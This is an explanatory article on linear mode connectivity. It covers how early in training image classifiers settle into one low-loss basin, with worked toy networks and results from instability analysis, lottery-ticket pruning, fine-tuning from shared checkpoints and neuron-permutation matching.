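# How early training commits a neural network to one solution: the evidence from linear mode connectivity

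## Background: loss, basins and the straight line between two networks

Linear mode connectivity is a relation between two trained neural networks of the same design. Each network can be described by a long list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length, so we can blend them. We might start with 90% of the first network and 10% of the second, then 80% and 20%, and so on until only the second remains. The pair is linearly mode connected if every blend performs about as well as the two originals, but not if the blends in the middle perform much worse.

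Since 2020, researchers have used this check to find out how early in training the outcome is settled. They copy a partly trained network, train the copies separately, and test blends of the resulting weights. If the blends perform well, the copies ended in the same connected region of good solutions, and their shared training had already determined which region. It is harder to tell whether the region also determines how a network solves its task, because two networks can reach the same test score using different rules.

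### Weights, loss and training noise

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The image classifiers in the early experiments have from a few hundred thousand to tens of millions of them. Each setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and it can be pictured as the height at each point in weight space. Many of the papers plot the error instead, which for a classifier is the share of examples it gets wrong.

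Training begins from an initialization, a random setting of the weights, and then usually proceeds by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD takes a small batch of training examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. After each pass through the data, it reshuffles the examples and makes another pass. Training a modest image classifier takes tens of thousands of steps.

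Two runs with the same initialization and settings still come out different, because the batches arrive in a different random order and, in many set-ups, each image is also randomly cropped or flipped (data augmentation). *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) calls this randomness SGD noise. This noise changes the weights substantially. When Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained on the same data in two different orders, the distance between the two resulting networks grew with the size of the training set as fast as each network's distance from its starting point. The remaining question is whether SGD noise also moves a run to a different basin, where a basin is a low-loss region whose members are all linearly connected to one another.

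Large models are usually trained in two rounds. Pretraining is the long first round on broad data, in which a language model, for example, learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning is a much shorter second round on a narrower task, starting from the pretrained weights. Two models fine-tuned from one base therefore share most of their training history. People merge such models in practice as well as in experiments. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes merging models fine-tuned from one base on different tasks as the most popular kind of merging among open-source developers.

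### The line and the barrier

To interpolate between networks with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ is to compute, weight by weight,

$$W_\alpha = \alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Each intermediate value of α gives a complete network that nobody trained but that can be run on data like any other. Averaging the two original networks' outputs is usually harmless, but averaging their weights can produce a useless network, because the weights in one layer multiply results that depend on the weights in earlier layers.

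The barrier is the largest rise in loss along this line, measured against the endpoints. The literature has two ways of doing the measuring. The first subtracts the mean of the two endpoint values:

$$B_{\text{mean}} = \max_{\alpha} L(W_\alpha) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(W_1) + L(W_2)\big).$$

Frankle and colleagues used this form with error in place of loss, tested 30 evenly spaced values of α, and treated a rise of under 2 percentage points as no barrier. Crisostomi still uses it, with loss. The second form subtracts whatever the loss would be at that point if it simply ran straight from one endpoint value to the other:

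$$B_{\text{line}} = \max_{\alpha} \Big( L(W_\alpha) - \big[\alpha L(W_1) + (1-\alpha) L(W_2)\big] \Big).$$

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) both define it this way.

The two formulas agree when the endpoints have equal loss. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1, the other has a loss of 0.3, and the loss climbs evenly between them. There is no bump, so the second formula gives 0, but the first gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Two networks trained the same way and tested on ordinary data seldom differ enough in loss for this to matter. On unusual test data they can differ a great deal, and then comparing numbers across papers requires checking which formula each paper uses. Such comparisons also require checking which dataset each paper uses, since the loss along a line can be flat on the training set and steep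 on another set.

### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to work out by hand already shows the main difficulty in reading a barrier. Take one input x, two hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\text{relu}(b_1 x) + a_2\,\text{relu}(b_2 x),$$

where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Give the first unit the weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and the second (−1, −1). For positive x only the first unit responds and the output is x. For negative x only the second responds, with relu(−x) = −x, and its factor of −1 turns that back into x. So the network computes f(x) = x.

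Now swap the units, so that the first has (−1, −1) and the second (1, 1). The sum has the same two terms in the other order, and the function is still f(x) = x. In weight space, though, all four numbers have changed sign. On the line between the two networks the first unit has $a_1 = b_1 = 2\alpha - 1$ and the second has $a_2 = b_2 = -(2\alpha - 1)$, and putting these into the formula gives

$$f(x) = (2\alpha - 1)^2\, x.$$

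If the task is to reproduce x, and the test examples are x = 1 and x = −1, the mean squared error is $(1 - (2\alpha-1)^2)^2$:

| α | Function | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25x | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25x | 0.5625 |
| 1 | x | 0 |

At the midpoint every weight is zero and the network outputs nothing at all. The barrier is 1 under either convention, between two networks that agree on every possible input. (The peak at the midpoint is typical of real networks too, according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*.)

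The units in real networks can be reordered in far more ways. A layer of d units has d! possible orders, which is 2 for the toy network and 3,628,800 for a layer of ten. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most trained networks would be linearly connected if one first put their units into matching order, and *Git Re-Basin* (2022) is the best-known attempt to do this matching.

Rescaling can also produce a barrier, even without reordering the units. Multiplying a unit's b by 10 and dividing its a by 10 leaves its output unchanged. But if both units of the original network are rescaled this way, the midpoint between the old and new versions computes 3.025x, for a loss of about 4.1. With a factor of 100, the loss is about 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves more generally that when the last two layers of a network allow this kind of rescaling,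 the barrier between two solutions can be arbitrarily large. The paper suggests that flat lines still occur in practice because SGD reaches only a small part of the possible solutions.

Could a bent route between the two swapped networks avoid the bump? With two units it can't. The weight $b_1$ must get from 1 to −1, so at some point it is 0 and the first unit is silent. The second unit can respond to only one of the two test inputs, the other gets an output of 0 where it should get 1 or −1, and the loss is at least 0.5. But add a third unit with weights (0, 0), and a free route opens up:

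1. Set $b_3$ to −1, which changes nothing while $a_3$ is 0. Then lower $a_3$ from 0 to −1 while raising $a_2$ from −1 to 0. The two always add up to −1, so the output for negative inputs never changes.
2. The second unit now has no influence, so $b_2$ can move from −1 to 1. Shift the positive inputs from the first unit to the second in the same gradual way.
3. Turn the first unit around, shift the negative inputs onto it from the third, and return the third unit to (0, 0).

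The units have swapped places, and the loss has stayed at exactly 0 throughout. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) makes the same argument with a slightly different toy network, as one possible explanation for its findings in large networks.

### Curved paths in 2018, one straight line in 2019

Before 2018, researchers usually assumed that training a network twice led to two separate valleys in the loss, with a region of high loss between them. The evidence was that the loss is high along the straight line between the two trained networks.

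Draxler and colleagues tested that picture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They trained ten networks of each design from different initializations. They then connected pairs of trained networks with a chain of intermediate ones, initially placed along the straight line between them. They adjusted each intermediate network to lower its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain, and added more networks wherever the loss still rose between neighbours. For one of their designs, a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the training loss averaged 0.0008 at the trained networks and 0.0046 at the worst point of the finished path, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. Test error rose from 5.6 to 6.0 percent. Among the deeper designs, the sets of test images that two trained networks got wrong overlapped by at most 70 percent, so the networks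 weren't equivalent, at least not in any simple way.

In the same year Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, got similar results with a simpler method. They put a single adjustable point between two trained networks and trained that point, repeatedly picking a random place on the bent path and adjusting the bend to lower the loss there. The gap between the bent route and the straight one is enormous. These are the worst values anywhere on each route, again for networks with different initializations:

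| Network and task | At the trained networks | On the straight line | On the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 (test error) | about 7% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 (test error) | about 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| Recurrent network, next-word prediction (test perplexity) | about 79 | 616 | 84 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90 percent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

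The function a network computes changes along those curves, even though the loss stays low. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40 percent of the way along a curve, and the pair did as well as the two independently trained endpoints combined. Combining predictions only helps when the networks make different mistakes.

This makes the curved test poor at telling runs apart. Frankle and colleagues expected such curves to join all the networks they studied, and a test that every pair passes can't show when a network committed to one solution. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) has since reported curves for an image generator and for a model that matches pictures to captions. The straight line is a stricter test, and independently trained networks generally fail it.

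By 2019 there was one known case of two trained networks joined by a straight line along which error did not rise. It appears in an appendix to Nagarajan and Kolter's paper on why a common kind of mathematical guarantee fails to explain how well networks do on new data. They trained two fully connected networks on handwritten digits from MNIST. The networks started from the same initialization but learned from independent random draws of training data, which Frankle and colleagues describe as disjoint subsets. Every network on the straight line between the two trained networks had the same test error as they did. They concluded that, for a fixed initialization, SGD explores the same basin whatever sample of data it gets.

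If that held in general, the starting weights alone would decide the basin, before the first step of training. It may not hold on harder tasks. The networks had several million weights (five layers, 1,024 units wide), but MNIST is very easy, and the error can stay low along a line even when the loss rises sharply. Garipov and colleagues joined two fully connected MNIST networks with *different* initializations by a straight line. The test error peaked at 3.2 percent, against 1.5 percent at the ends, while the training loss rose from 0.018 to 0.657. A flat error curve on MNIST is therefore weaker evidence than one on photographs, where the error on a failed line rises to the level of random guessing.

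It was therefore unclear whether a run commits to its basin at initialization, as the MNIST result suggests, or at some later step. Instability analysis can test this by splitting a run into copies at a chosen step and measuring the barrier between them.

The other is whether the basin fixes the generalization strategy, the rule that a model in effect follows, as shown by its outputs on inputs unlike its training data. The swapped units already show that a barrier doesn't always mean a difference in strategy. Networks with no barrier between them can also differ in strategy. Suppose that the two-unit network has only one training example, x = 1 with the correct output 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fit it by computing x. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) fit it by computing the absolute value of x. Every blend of the two networks also fits, because the second unit outputs 0 at x = 1, so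 the barrier is zero and the networks are in one basin of the training loss. But at x = −1 the first network outputs −1 and the second outputs 1. Do networks that people actually train ever share a basin but follow different strategies, or does each basin have its own strategy?

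## 2020: Image classifiers become stable to training noise early

Frankle and colleagues introduced instability analysis to find the step at which a run commits to its basin. For a chosen step k, it works like this:

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Copy it, and train both copies to the end with different SGD noise.
3. Measure the error barrier between the two finished networks, using 30 blends.

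The result is the instability of the network at step k. To get a steadier estimate, they averaged it over nine combinations, with three runs from each of three initializations. They called a network stable if its instability was below 2 percentage points. That margin allows for noise in the measurement and is about as large as the rises in error that Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues had measured along their curved paths. For example, if two copies of a classifier both finish with 8 percent error, every blend of the two must have an error below 10 percent for the network to count as stable.

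They then repeated the procedure for many values of k. At k = 0, the copies share only their starting weights. If k is the last step, the copies are identical, so the barrier between them is zero. Every network must therefore become stable at some point in training, and the purpose of varying k is to find out how early that happens.

### When the networks became stable

The experiments covered five main networks. LeNet, a small fully connected network, learned to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 learned to classify the images in CIFAR-10. Both are convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, two larger convolutional networks, learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

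With k = 0, only LeNet was stable, and its error rose by less than one percentage point along the line. For the other four networks, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. Nagarajan and Kolter's conclusion that the starting weights determine the basin is therefore true on MNIST but not on photographs.

The four unstable networks all became stable later in the run:

| Network and data | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that step | Final test error |
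|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | step 0 | 0% | (untrained) | 1.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

These networks settle on a basin early in training, but by then they have already made most of their improvement in accuracy. ResNet-20's error falls from 90 percent, the level of random guessing, to 25 percent by step 2,000. That is about four fifths of its eventual improvement in 3 percent of its training. ResNet-50 has made about three fifths of its improvement by epoch 18.

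The steps in the table also depend on the 2-point margin. Instability falls gradually as k grows, so a stricter margin would give a somewhat later step for lock-in, the point after which ordinary randomness no longer changes which basin a run reaches.

The table uses error on test images. For LeNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, instability is almost identical on training and test images. But ResNet-50 became stable later on its training images than on its test images, and Inception-v3 did not become stable on its training images at any k that Frankle and colleagues tried. The evidence for early lock-in in Inception-v3, which had the best ImageNet accuracy in the study, therefore comes only from test error.

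Overfitting might explain part of this gap, since it can mask a barrier in the test loss. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) report an extreme case in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*. They interpolated between small fully connected networks with different initializations, all trained on the same half of CIFAR-10. The training loss had a clear barrier, and training accuracy fell by about 80 percent along the line, but the test loss had only a flat stretch where that barrier was. The trained networks already did badly on the test images, so the interpolated networks had less room to do worse. Inception-v3 is a far better classifier than these networks, so it has at most a mild form of the same problem.

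### Did the copies just run out of time?

The barrier might have shrunk at larger k only because the copies had fewer steps after the split in which to drift apart. In that case, instability analysis would not measure anything about the state of the network at step k. With a larger k, the copies also miss the beginning of the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. For ResNet-20 it started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at step 32,000 and again at step 48,000.

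Frankle and colleagues tested whether copies made later in training were stable because they had less training time left. Whatever the step k at which they copied ResNet-20, they trained both copies for the full 63,000 steps and restarted the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. They did the same for VGG-16. The instability curves with and without the extra training were indistinguishable, so the shorter remaining time did not produce the stability.

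They ran this control only on the CIFAR-10 networks, where the objection was weakest because a ResNet-20 copied at step 2,000 still has 97 percent of its training ahead. The same check would also be useful for ResNet-50, which has only 80 percent of its training left when copied at epoch 18.

Shapira, in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Branching SGD Trajectories*, separated the two quantities more completely by varying both the number of steps that two runs share and the number they then take separately. He trained one main run and saved it after every epoch. From each saved point, he started a second run with a new data order and measured the loss barrier between the two runs at matching steps. The networks were small or old designs trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

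The barrier between two runs depended on how long they had trained together as well as how long they trained apart. For runs that split very early, it grew with the number of separate steps. When the runs had trained together long enough before splitting, it stayed low however long they trained apart. On CIFAR-10, two branches from a network with about 50 percent accuracy both reached about 70 percent and were still linearly connected, even though their weights and predictions had kept moving apart.

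Shapira's study is small, and he describes it as work in progress. He repeated the procedure only twice per network, and his CIFAR-10 network ended with an accuracy of 71 percent, about 20 points below ResNet-20. Still, his results agree with a similar check in the 2020 paper, where Frankle and colleagues measured the barrier between copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 after every epoch. When the copies split at step 0, a barrier appeared quickly and grew as the networks improved. When they split at step 2,000, there was generally no barrier at any epoch, so the copies stayed in one connected region throughout training rather than separating and later rejoining.

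### Sparse subnetworks and lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis, named in the 2020 paper's title, addresses an older puzzle about small networks. Engineers had long known that they could remove most of a trained network's weights, often 90 percent, and lose no accuracy after a little more training. But an equally small network trained from scratch usually performs worse. The hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, is that a large, randomly initialized network already contains a small subnetwork that could have reached full accuracy if trained on its own.

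They looked for such subnetworks by working backwards. The method, iterative magnitude pruning, goes as follows:

1. Train the full network to the end.
2. Remove the 20 percent of the weights that are closest to zero.
3. Set the remaining weights back to their values at initialization.
4. Train this smaller network, remove another 20 percent, and so on.

After eight rounds, 16.8 percent of the weights are left. The method worked for LeNet on MNIST, but it failed in harder settings. With 16.8 percent of its weights, ResNet-20 fell 3.2 percentage points short of the full network's accuracy and did no better than a network with the same share of weights removed at random. VGG-16 fell short by 2.8 points, and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 by 2.4 points each. Lowering the learning rate, or raising it slowly at the start of training, made the method work for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but nobody had a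 good explanation.

Frankle and colleagues also ran instability analysis on the subnetworks. They trained each pruned network twice from its initial weights, with different SGD noise, and interpolated between the two sets of trained weights. The subnetworks of LeNet, and those of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with the gentler learning rates, were stable and matched the full network's accuracy. All the subnetworks that fell short of that accuracy were unstable.

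Since the full networks became stable after some training, the researchers tested whether the subnetworks would too. They changed the third step of the pruning method to set the remaining weights back to their values at some early step k instead of step 0, which they call rewinding. The subnetwork of ResNet-20 became stable when rewound to step 500, that of VGG-16 at step 1,000, that of ResNet-50 at epoch 5, and that of Inception-v3 at epoch 6. At about the same points, the subnetworks began to match the accuracy of the full networks. Subnetworks made by removing weights at random never became stable or reached full accuracy at these sizes, whatever the rewinding point, with LeNet again a partial exception.

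The condition applies to the subnetwork. Crisostomi restates it as requiring the full network to be robust to SGD noise, but the ImageNet results don't fit that version. The subnetwork of ResNet-50 works from epoch 5, while the full network stays unstable until epoch 18.

An unpruned network can be accurate without being stable. An ordinary ResNet-20 classifies 91.7 percent of test images correctly, even though two copies split at step 0 end in different basins. Different basins can evidently be equally good when a network has more weights than it needs. Stability and accuracy are linked only after heavy pruning, and only within a certain range. ResNet-20 subnetworks with between 51.2 and 13.4 percent of their weights remaining reach full accuracy when they become stable. With more than 80 percent remaining, even random pruning doesn't reduce accuracy. With less than 13.4 percent, no tested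 rewinding point restores full accuracy, though the error still drops when the subnetwork becomes stable.

The experiments can't settle whether instability causes the loss of accuracy. Rewinding to a later step changes the subnetwork's starting weights, and better starting weights could improve its accuracy and its stability separately. The result is better treated as a second reason to think that something important happens in the first few percent of training, because small subnetworks become trainable during the same short period that determines which basin the network ends up in.

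### Learning rate, depth and data

The steps at which the 2020 networks became stable are specific to those networks and their settings. Later experiments changed the settings one at a time.

In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) looked for a very simple network whose copies reliably stay connected, then changed its training, design and data to see what breaks the connection. They always split the copies at initialization, so they found which settings make a network stable from step 0, as LeNet was, and which prevent it, but did not measure how the settings change the step at which stability begins.

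They first trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. With plain SGD, it was stable from the start. They then switched to Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and varied the learning rate. They also tried warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually from a low value over the first 5 percent of training.

| Training method | Learning rate | Warm-up | Barrier (test error, percentage points) |
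|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.1 | no | 0.05 |
| Adam | 0.001 | no | 0.06 |
| Adam | 0.005 | no | 2.86 |
| Adam | 0.005 | yes | 0.23 |

The last two rows show the effect of warm-up. It changes only the first 5 percent of the run, and the learning rate is as high as before for the rest, yet the barrier almost disappears. As Altıntaş and colleagues point out, this suggests that the copies diverge early, which agrees with the earlier results from instability analysis, a different method.

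Depth raised the barrier, by an amount that depended heavily on the training method. One experiment used networks of up to eight layers with no relu or other nonlinearity between the layers, so each network could only compute a linear function. The eight-layer version had a barrier of 0.06 points when trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, and 74 points when trained with Adam at 0.001. With the nonlinearity restored, deeper networks had larger barriers even with SGD. The barrier also rose with the difficulty of the dataset, from MNIST through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet.

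Networks stayed connected when each unit in a layer received input from its own small patch of the image, but a barrier began to appear when the units also shared weights, as in a convolutional network. This may be one reason why the convolutional networks of 2020 were unstable at step 0 and the fully connected LeNet was not, although LeNet also had the easiest task.

Evidence on batch size is mixed. Altıntaş and colleagues saw no significant effect from changing it in their preliminary experiments. But in *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that batches four times as large made training more stable for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. A warm-up ten times as long and a shallower, wider network also made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights during training) made it less stable. Unlike instability analysis, their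 test gives both copies the same data order and slightly changes the weights of one. Near initialization, changing a single weight was enough to separate them. Even the wide, shallow network with the long warm-up had barriers when they disturbed it at step 0.

There is a simple reason to expect learning rate and batch size to work in similar ways. Hepburn and colleagues use a formula from Smith and Le for the scale of the noise in training with small batches:

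$$g = \varepsilon\left(\frac{N}{B} - 1\right),$$

where ε is the learning rate, N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. For the standard ResNet-20, with ε = 0.1, N = 50,000 and B = 128, this gives about 39. Batches of 512 would bring it down to 9.7, and a learning rate of 0.01 would bring it down to 3.9. If a batch contains the whole training set, there is no batch noise left and g is 0. The formula is only a rough guide here, since it leaves out depth and the choice between SGD and Adam, both of which made a large difference in the experiments above.

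In the experiments so far, both copies of the network learned from the same examples. Hepburn and colleagues instead trained each copy on a different random half of the training set. They matched the order of the labels, so each batch had the same mix of classes for both copies and only the images differed. Like Altıntaş and colleagues, they split the copies at step 0, before any training.

With batches of 32 images, only the networks with a single hidden layer stayed reliably connected. For deeper networks, larger batches or a lower learning rate mostly repaired the damage. These are results for CIFAR-10, measured on test images:

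| Network | Batch size | Learning rate | Loss barrier | Change in accuracy on the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 32 | 0.0001 | 1.05 | −43 |
| VGG-11 | 1,024 | 0.0001 | 0.00 | −1 |
| VGG-19 | 1,024 | 0.0001 | 0.27 | −25 |
| ResNet-22 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1.71 | −28 |
| ResNet-22 | 1,024 | 0.0001 | 0.14 | −1 |

The deeper VGG-19 kept a barrier under settings that were gentle enough for VGG-11, which agrees with the 2023 finding on depth.

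Even on MNIST, the loss barrier depended on the training settings. A network with three hidden layers had an average barrier of 2.35 with batches of 32, but only 0.02 with batches of 1,024. Nagarajan and Kolter found no barrier between copies trained on separate MNIST data. Their training settings, as well as the easy task, may therefore help explain their result.

Splitting the classes unevenly was harder to repair. One half of the data held 20 percent of the images from five classes and 80 percent from the other five. ResNet-22 at the lower learning rate, which had been nearly connected with an even split, now had a loss barrier of 1.95, and accuracy fell by 29 points on the line between the two networks. VGG-11 still had no barrier. Hepburn and colleagues suspect that the barrier comes from the shortcuts in ResNets, which carry the output of early layers past later ones and so preserve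 fine detail that differs between the two halves, but they did not test this.

These studies show convincingly that less noise and shallower networks make copies more likely to stay linearly connected. But none of them repeats the 2020 sweep over k with different settings on a large network, so we can only guess how many steps earlier ResNet-50 would become stable with a given change in the learning rate.

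### One region, many networks

A stable run has settled on a region of weight space, but it can still end at very different points within that region. Frankle and colleagues found that for ResNet-20 copied at step 2,000 and VGG-16 copied at step 1,000, the distance between the two finished copies was more than half the distance the network travels over the whole of training. The fraction was about a quarter for ResNet-50 and about a half for Inception-v3. When they became stable, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were still closer to their starting weights than to their final ones.

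The distance between copies also shrinks smoothly as k grows, with no visible change at the step where the barrier vanishes, so that step can't be identified from distance alone.

The 2020 onsets are based on classification error, and two networks can be connected by that measure but not by loss, or the reverse. Hepburn and colleagues trained copies of a fully connected network with three hidden layers on separate halves of CIFAR-10. With batches of 32, there was no barrier in test loss on the line between the copies' weights, yet accuracy fell by 16 points. With batches of 1,024, the loss barrier was 1.01, but accuracy fell by only 3 points. They also trained copies on satellite images taken in different bands of light. The loss barriers were close to zero, but the interpolated networks did up to 15 percent worse than the copies themselves.

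What about behavior? In an appendix, Frankle and colleagues counted the test images on which the two finished copies gave different answers. If sharing a basin made networks behave alike, this number should drop when a network becomes stable. For the full networks it didn't. The copies disagreed on about as many images whether they had split at step 0 and landed in different basins, or had split later and landed in the same one. (The exceptions were two ResNet-20 variants with gentler learning rates, whose disagreements declined a little for the latest splits.)

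The heavily pruned networks behaved differently. Two copies of the ResNet-20 subnetwork that started from step 0 disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images. Each copy got about 1,100 images wrong, so they disagreed on half of the 2,200 images that were possible at most. Two copies rewound to a step at which the subnetwork was stable disagreed on about 350 images out of a possible 1,700, or 21 percent. Disagreement therefore fell by much more than the improvement in accuracy alone would explain.

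Hepburn and colleagues also found that networks from one basin make similar mistakes. Pairs of ResNets taken from a single connected line gave the same wrong answer on about 20 percent of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with about 10 percent for ResNets with different initializations. But many of the networks on that line were blends of the same two endpoints, so they can be expected to resemble each other. They also shared an initialization, unlike the networks they were compared with. In the 2020 count of disagreements, where all the copies shared an initialization, full networks from the same basin disagreed as often as those from different basins.

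None of these counts can show which generalization strategy a network uses, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. Suppose one copy classifies cows by their outline and another by the grass they stand on. If nearly every cow in the test set stands on grass, the two copies will agree on nearly all of them. They may still disagree on a few hundred blurred or half-hidden animals, but for reasons unrelated to the grass. Telling the copies apart would require images such as cows on a beach, which the 2020 experiments did not include.

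## 2020–2022: The case that separate runs reach the same basin

ResNet-20 commits to a basin in the first 3 percent of its training. This would matter little if every basin contained the same solutions, and there is a good case that they do. Independently trained networks may learn the same features but store them in differently numbered neurons, like the two-unit network and its swapped version. Moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's would then mix neurons that don't match, and early training would determine only how the neurons are numbered.

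### Image networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared ResNet-50s that started from the same ImageNet-pretrained weights with ResNet-50s that started from random weights. Each network then learned one of four tasks from 50,000 images. Three of the tasks came from DomainNet, which has pictures of the same 345 kinds of object in different styles. One task used photographs, one used clip art, and one used quick sketches from an online drawing game. The fourth task was to detect five conditions in chest X-rays.

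Two networks fine-tuned on the same task generally had no barrier between them, and some blends of their weights did slightly better than either network. Two networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier, which was only slightly smaller when both started from the same random weights. This is consistent with what Frankle and colleagues found for large networks split at step 0.

Learning rate doesn't explain why only the networks trained from scratch had barriers on the X-rays. A low learning rate can remove a barrier by itself, and fine-tuning tends to work best with a low one, but the networks trained from scratch had barriers at both rates tried, 0.1 and 0.02. Fine-tuning failed altogether at 0.1. Distance doesn't explain the result either. On clip art, two networks trained from scratch were much farther apart than two fine-tuned ones (822 versus 178), but on the X-rays the distances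 were closer (255 versus 200), and still only the networks trained from scratch had a barrier.

The most surprising result is in an appendix. Neyshabur and colleagues also interpolated between networks fine-tuned on *different* DomainNet styles, such as one trained on photographs and one on clip art, and tested the blends on a single style. Accuracy rose in the middle of the line. They concluded that their fine-tuned networks for all three styles were in one shared basin. These copies had gone on to different tasks, and the basin from pretraining still held. (Some text classifiers fine-tuned from a single checkpoint broke this pattern in 2022.)

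Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from checkpoints saved during pretraining. Starting from later checkpoints improved the final accuracy on sketches until about checkpoint 10, and on photographs and clip art until checkpoint 60. They took the plateau as a sign that pretraining had entered its final basin. This is weak evidence of when that happened, because a single entry into one basin can't explain two plateaus so far apart, and accuracy after fine-tuning is only an indirect sign of a barrier.

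They also found that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes, and the X-ray results support this. Across the five conditions combined, two fine-tuned networks disagreed on 34 percent of the cases that at least one of them got wrong, compared with 40 percent for two networks trained from scratch. On clip art, the fine-tuned pair also disagreed on fewer images, 1,203 against 1,631, but fine-tuned networks made far fewer mistakes overall, with an accuracy of 74 percent against 58. As a share of the images that at least one network got wrong, disagreement was higher for the fine-tuned pair, at 28 percent against 23. By this measure, sharing a basin made the networks' mistakes more alike on the X-rays but not on clip art.

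### Matching the neurons of separate networks

The results on shared pretraining don't cover networks trained from scratch, which do have loss barriers between them. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues proposed that these barriers arise because the networks' neurons are in different orders. They conjectured that, for most SGD solutions of sufficiently wide networks, putting the neurons in a matching order removes the barriers.

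They proved a version of this for wide two-layer networks at initialization, before any training. For trained networks, their evidence was indirect. They randomly shuffled the neurons of one trained network and found that the barriers between the shuffled versions had much the same distribution as the barriers between independently trained networks. This would happen if independent runs produced shuffled copies of the same network, but it might also happen if they learned quite different things. When linear interpolation between two networks fails, the error along the line tends to rise to the level of random guessing, whichever networks are at the ends.

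A direct test requires finding the right order, and the number of candidates is absurd: about 10 to the power of 55,109 for ResNet-50. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, in *Git Re-Basin*, gave three methods of searching for a good order. The fastest, weight matching, never looks at any data. It reorders network B to bring it as close as possible to network A in weight space:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
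2. Pick a layer and hold the order of every other layer fixed.
3. Score each neuron of A in that layer against each neuron of B. To get the score, multiply the two neurons' corresponding incoming weights and add up the products, then do the same for their outgoing weights and add that to the total. Neurons with similar connections score high.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and put B's neurons into that order.
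5. Go on to another layer, and keep cycling through the layers until nothing changes.

In the two-unit example, A has units (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and B has the same units in the opposite order. A's first unit scores 1 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −2 against B's first and 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 against B's second. A's second unit scores 2 against B's first and −2 against B's second. Keeping the original order gives a total of −4 and swapping gives 4, so the method swaps B's units. B is then identical to A, and the barrier disappears.

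With one hidden layer, a single pass finds the best order. Deeper networks are harder because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on the others. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard (there is no known fast method for the general case), and cycling through the layers can stop at a combination that is good but not the best. In practice, the cycling took seconds to a few minutes. Of the other two methods, one pairs neurons that respond alike to the training data, and it did about as well. The other directly adjusts the order to lower the loss at the midpoint. It gave slightly better results than the first two but took far more computation.

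On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained from different initializations. On CIFAR-10, weight matching was the first method to remove the barrier between independently trained ResNets, but only when the networks were very wide. ResNet-20 needed about 32 times its normal width, or roughly a thousand times as many weights. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by only 67 percent, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that wider networks would remove the rest.

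A barrier can remain after matching even if the networks learned the same things. *REPAIR* (2022) shows that averaging causes variance collapse, in which neurons in deeper layers of the averaged network respond less to changes in the input, until those in the last layers are almost constant. If two matched neurons have equal variance but a correlation of only 0.5, their average has 75 percent of that variance, and later layers build on the weakened signal. Correcting the neurons' statistics after averaging extended the matching results to more kinds of network, so some of the barrier had come from weak signals.

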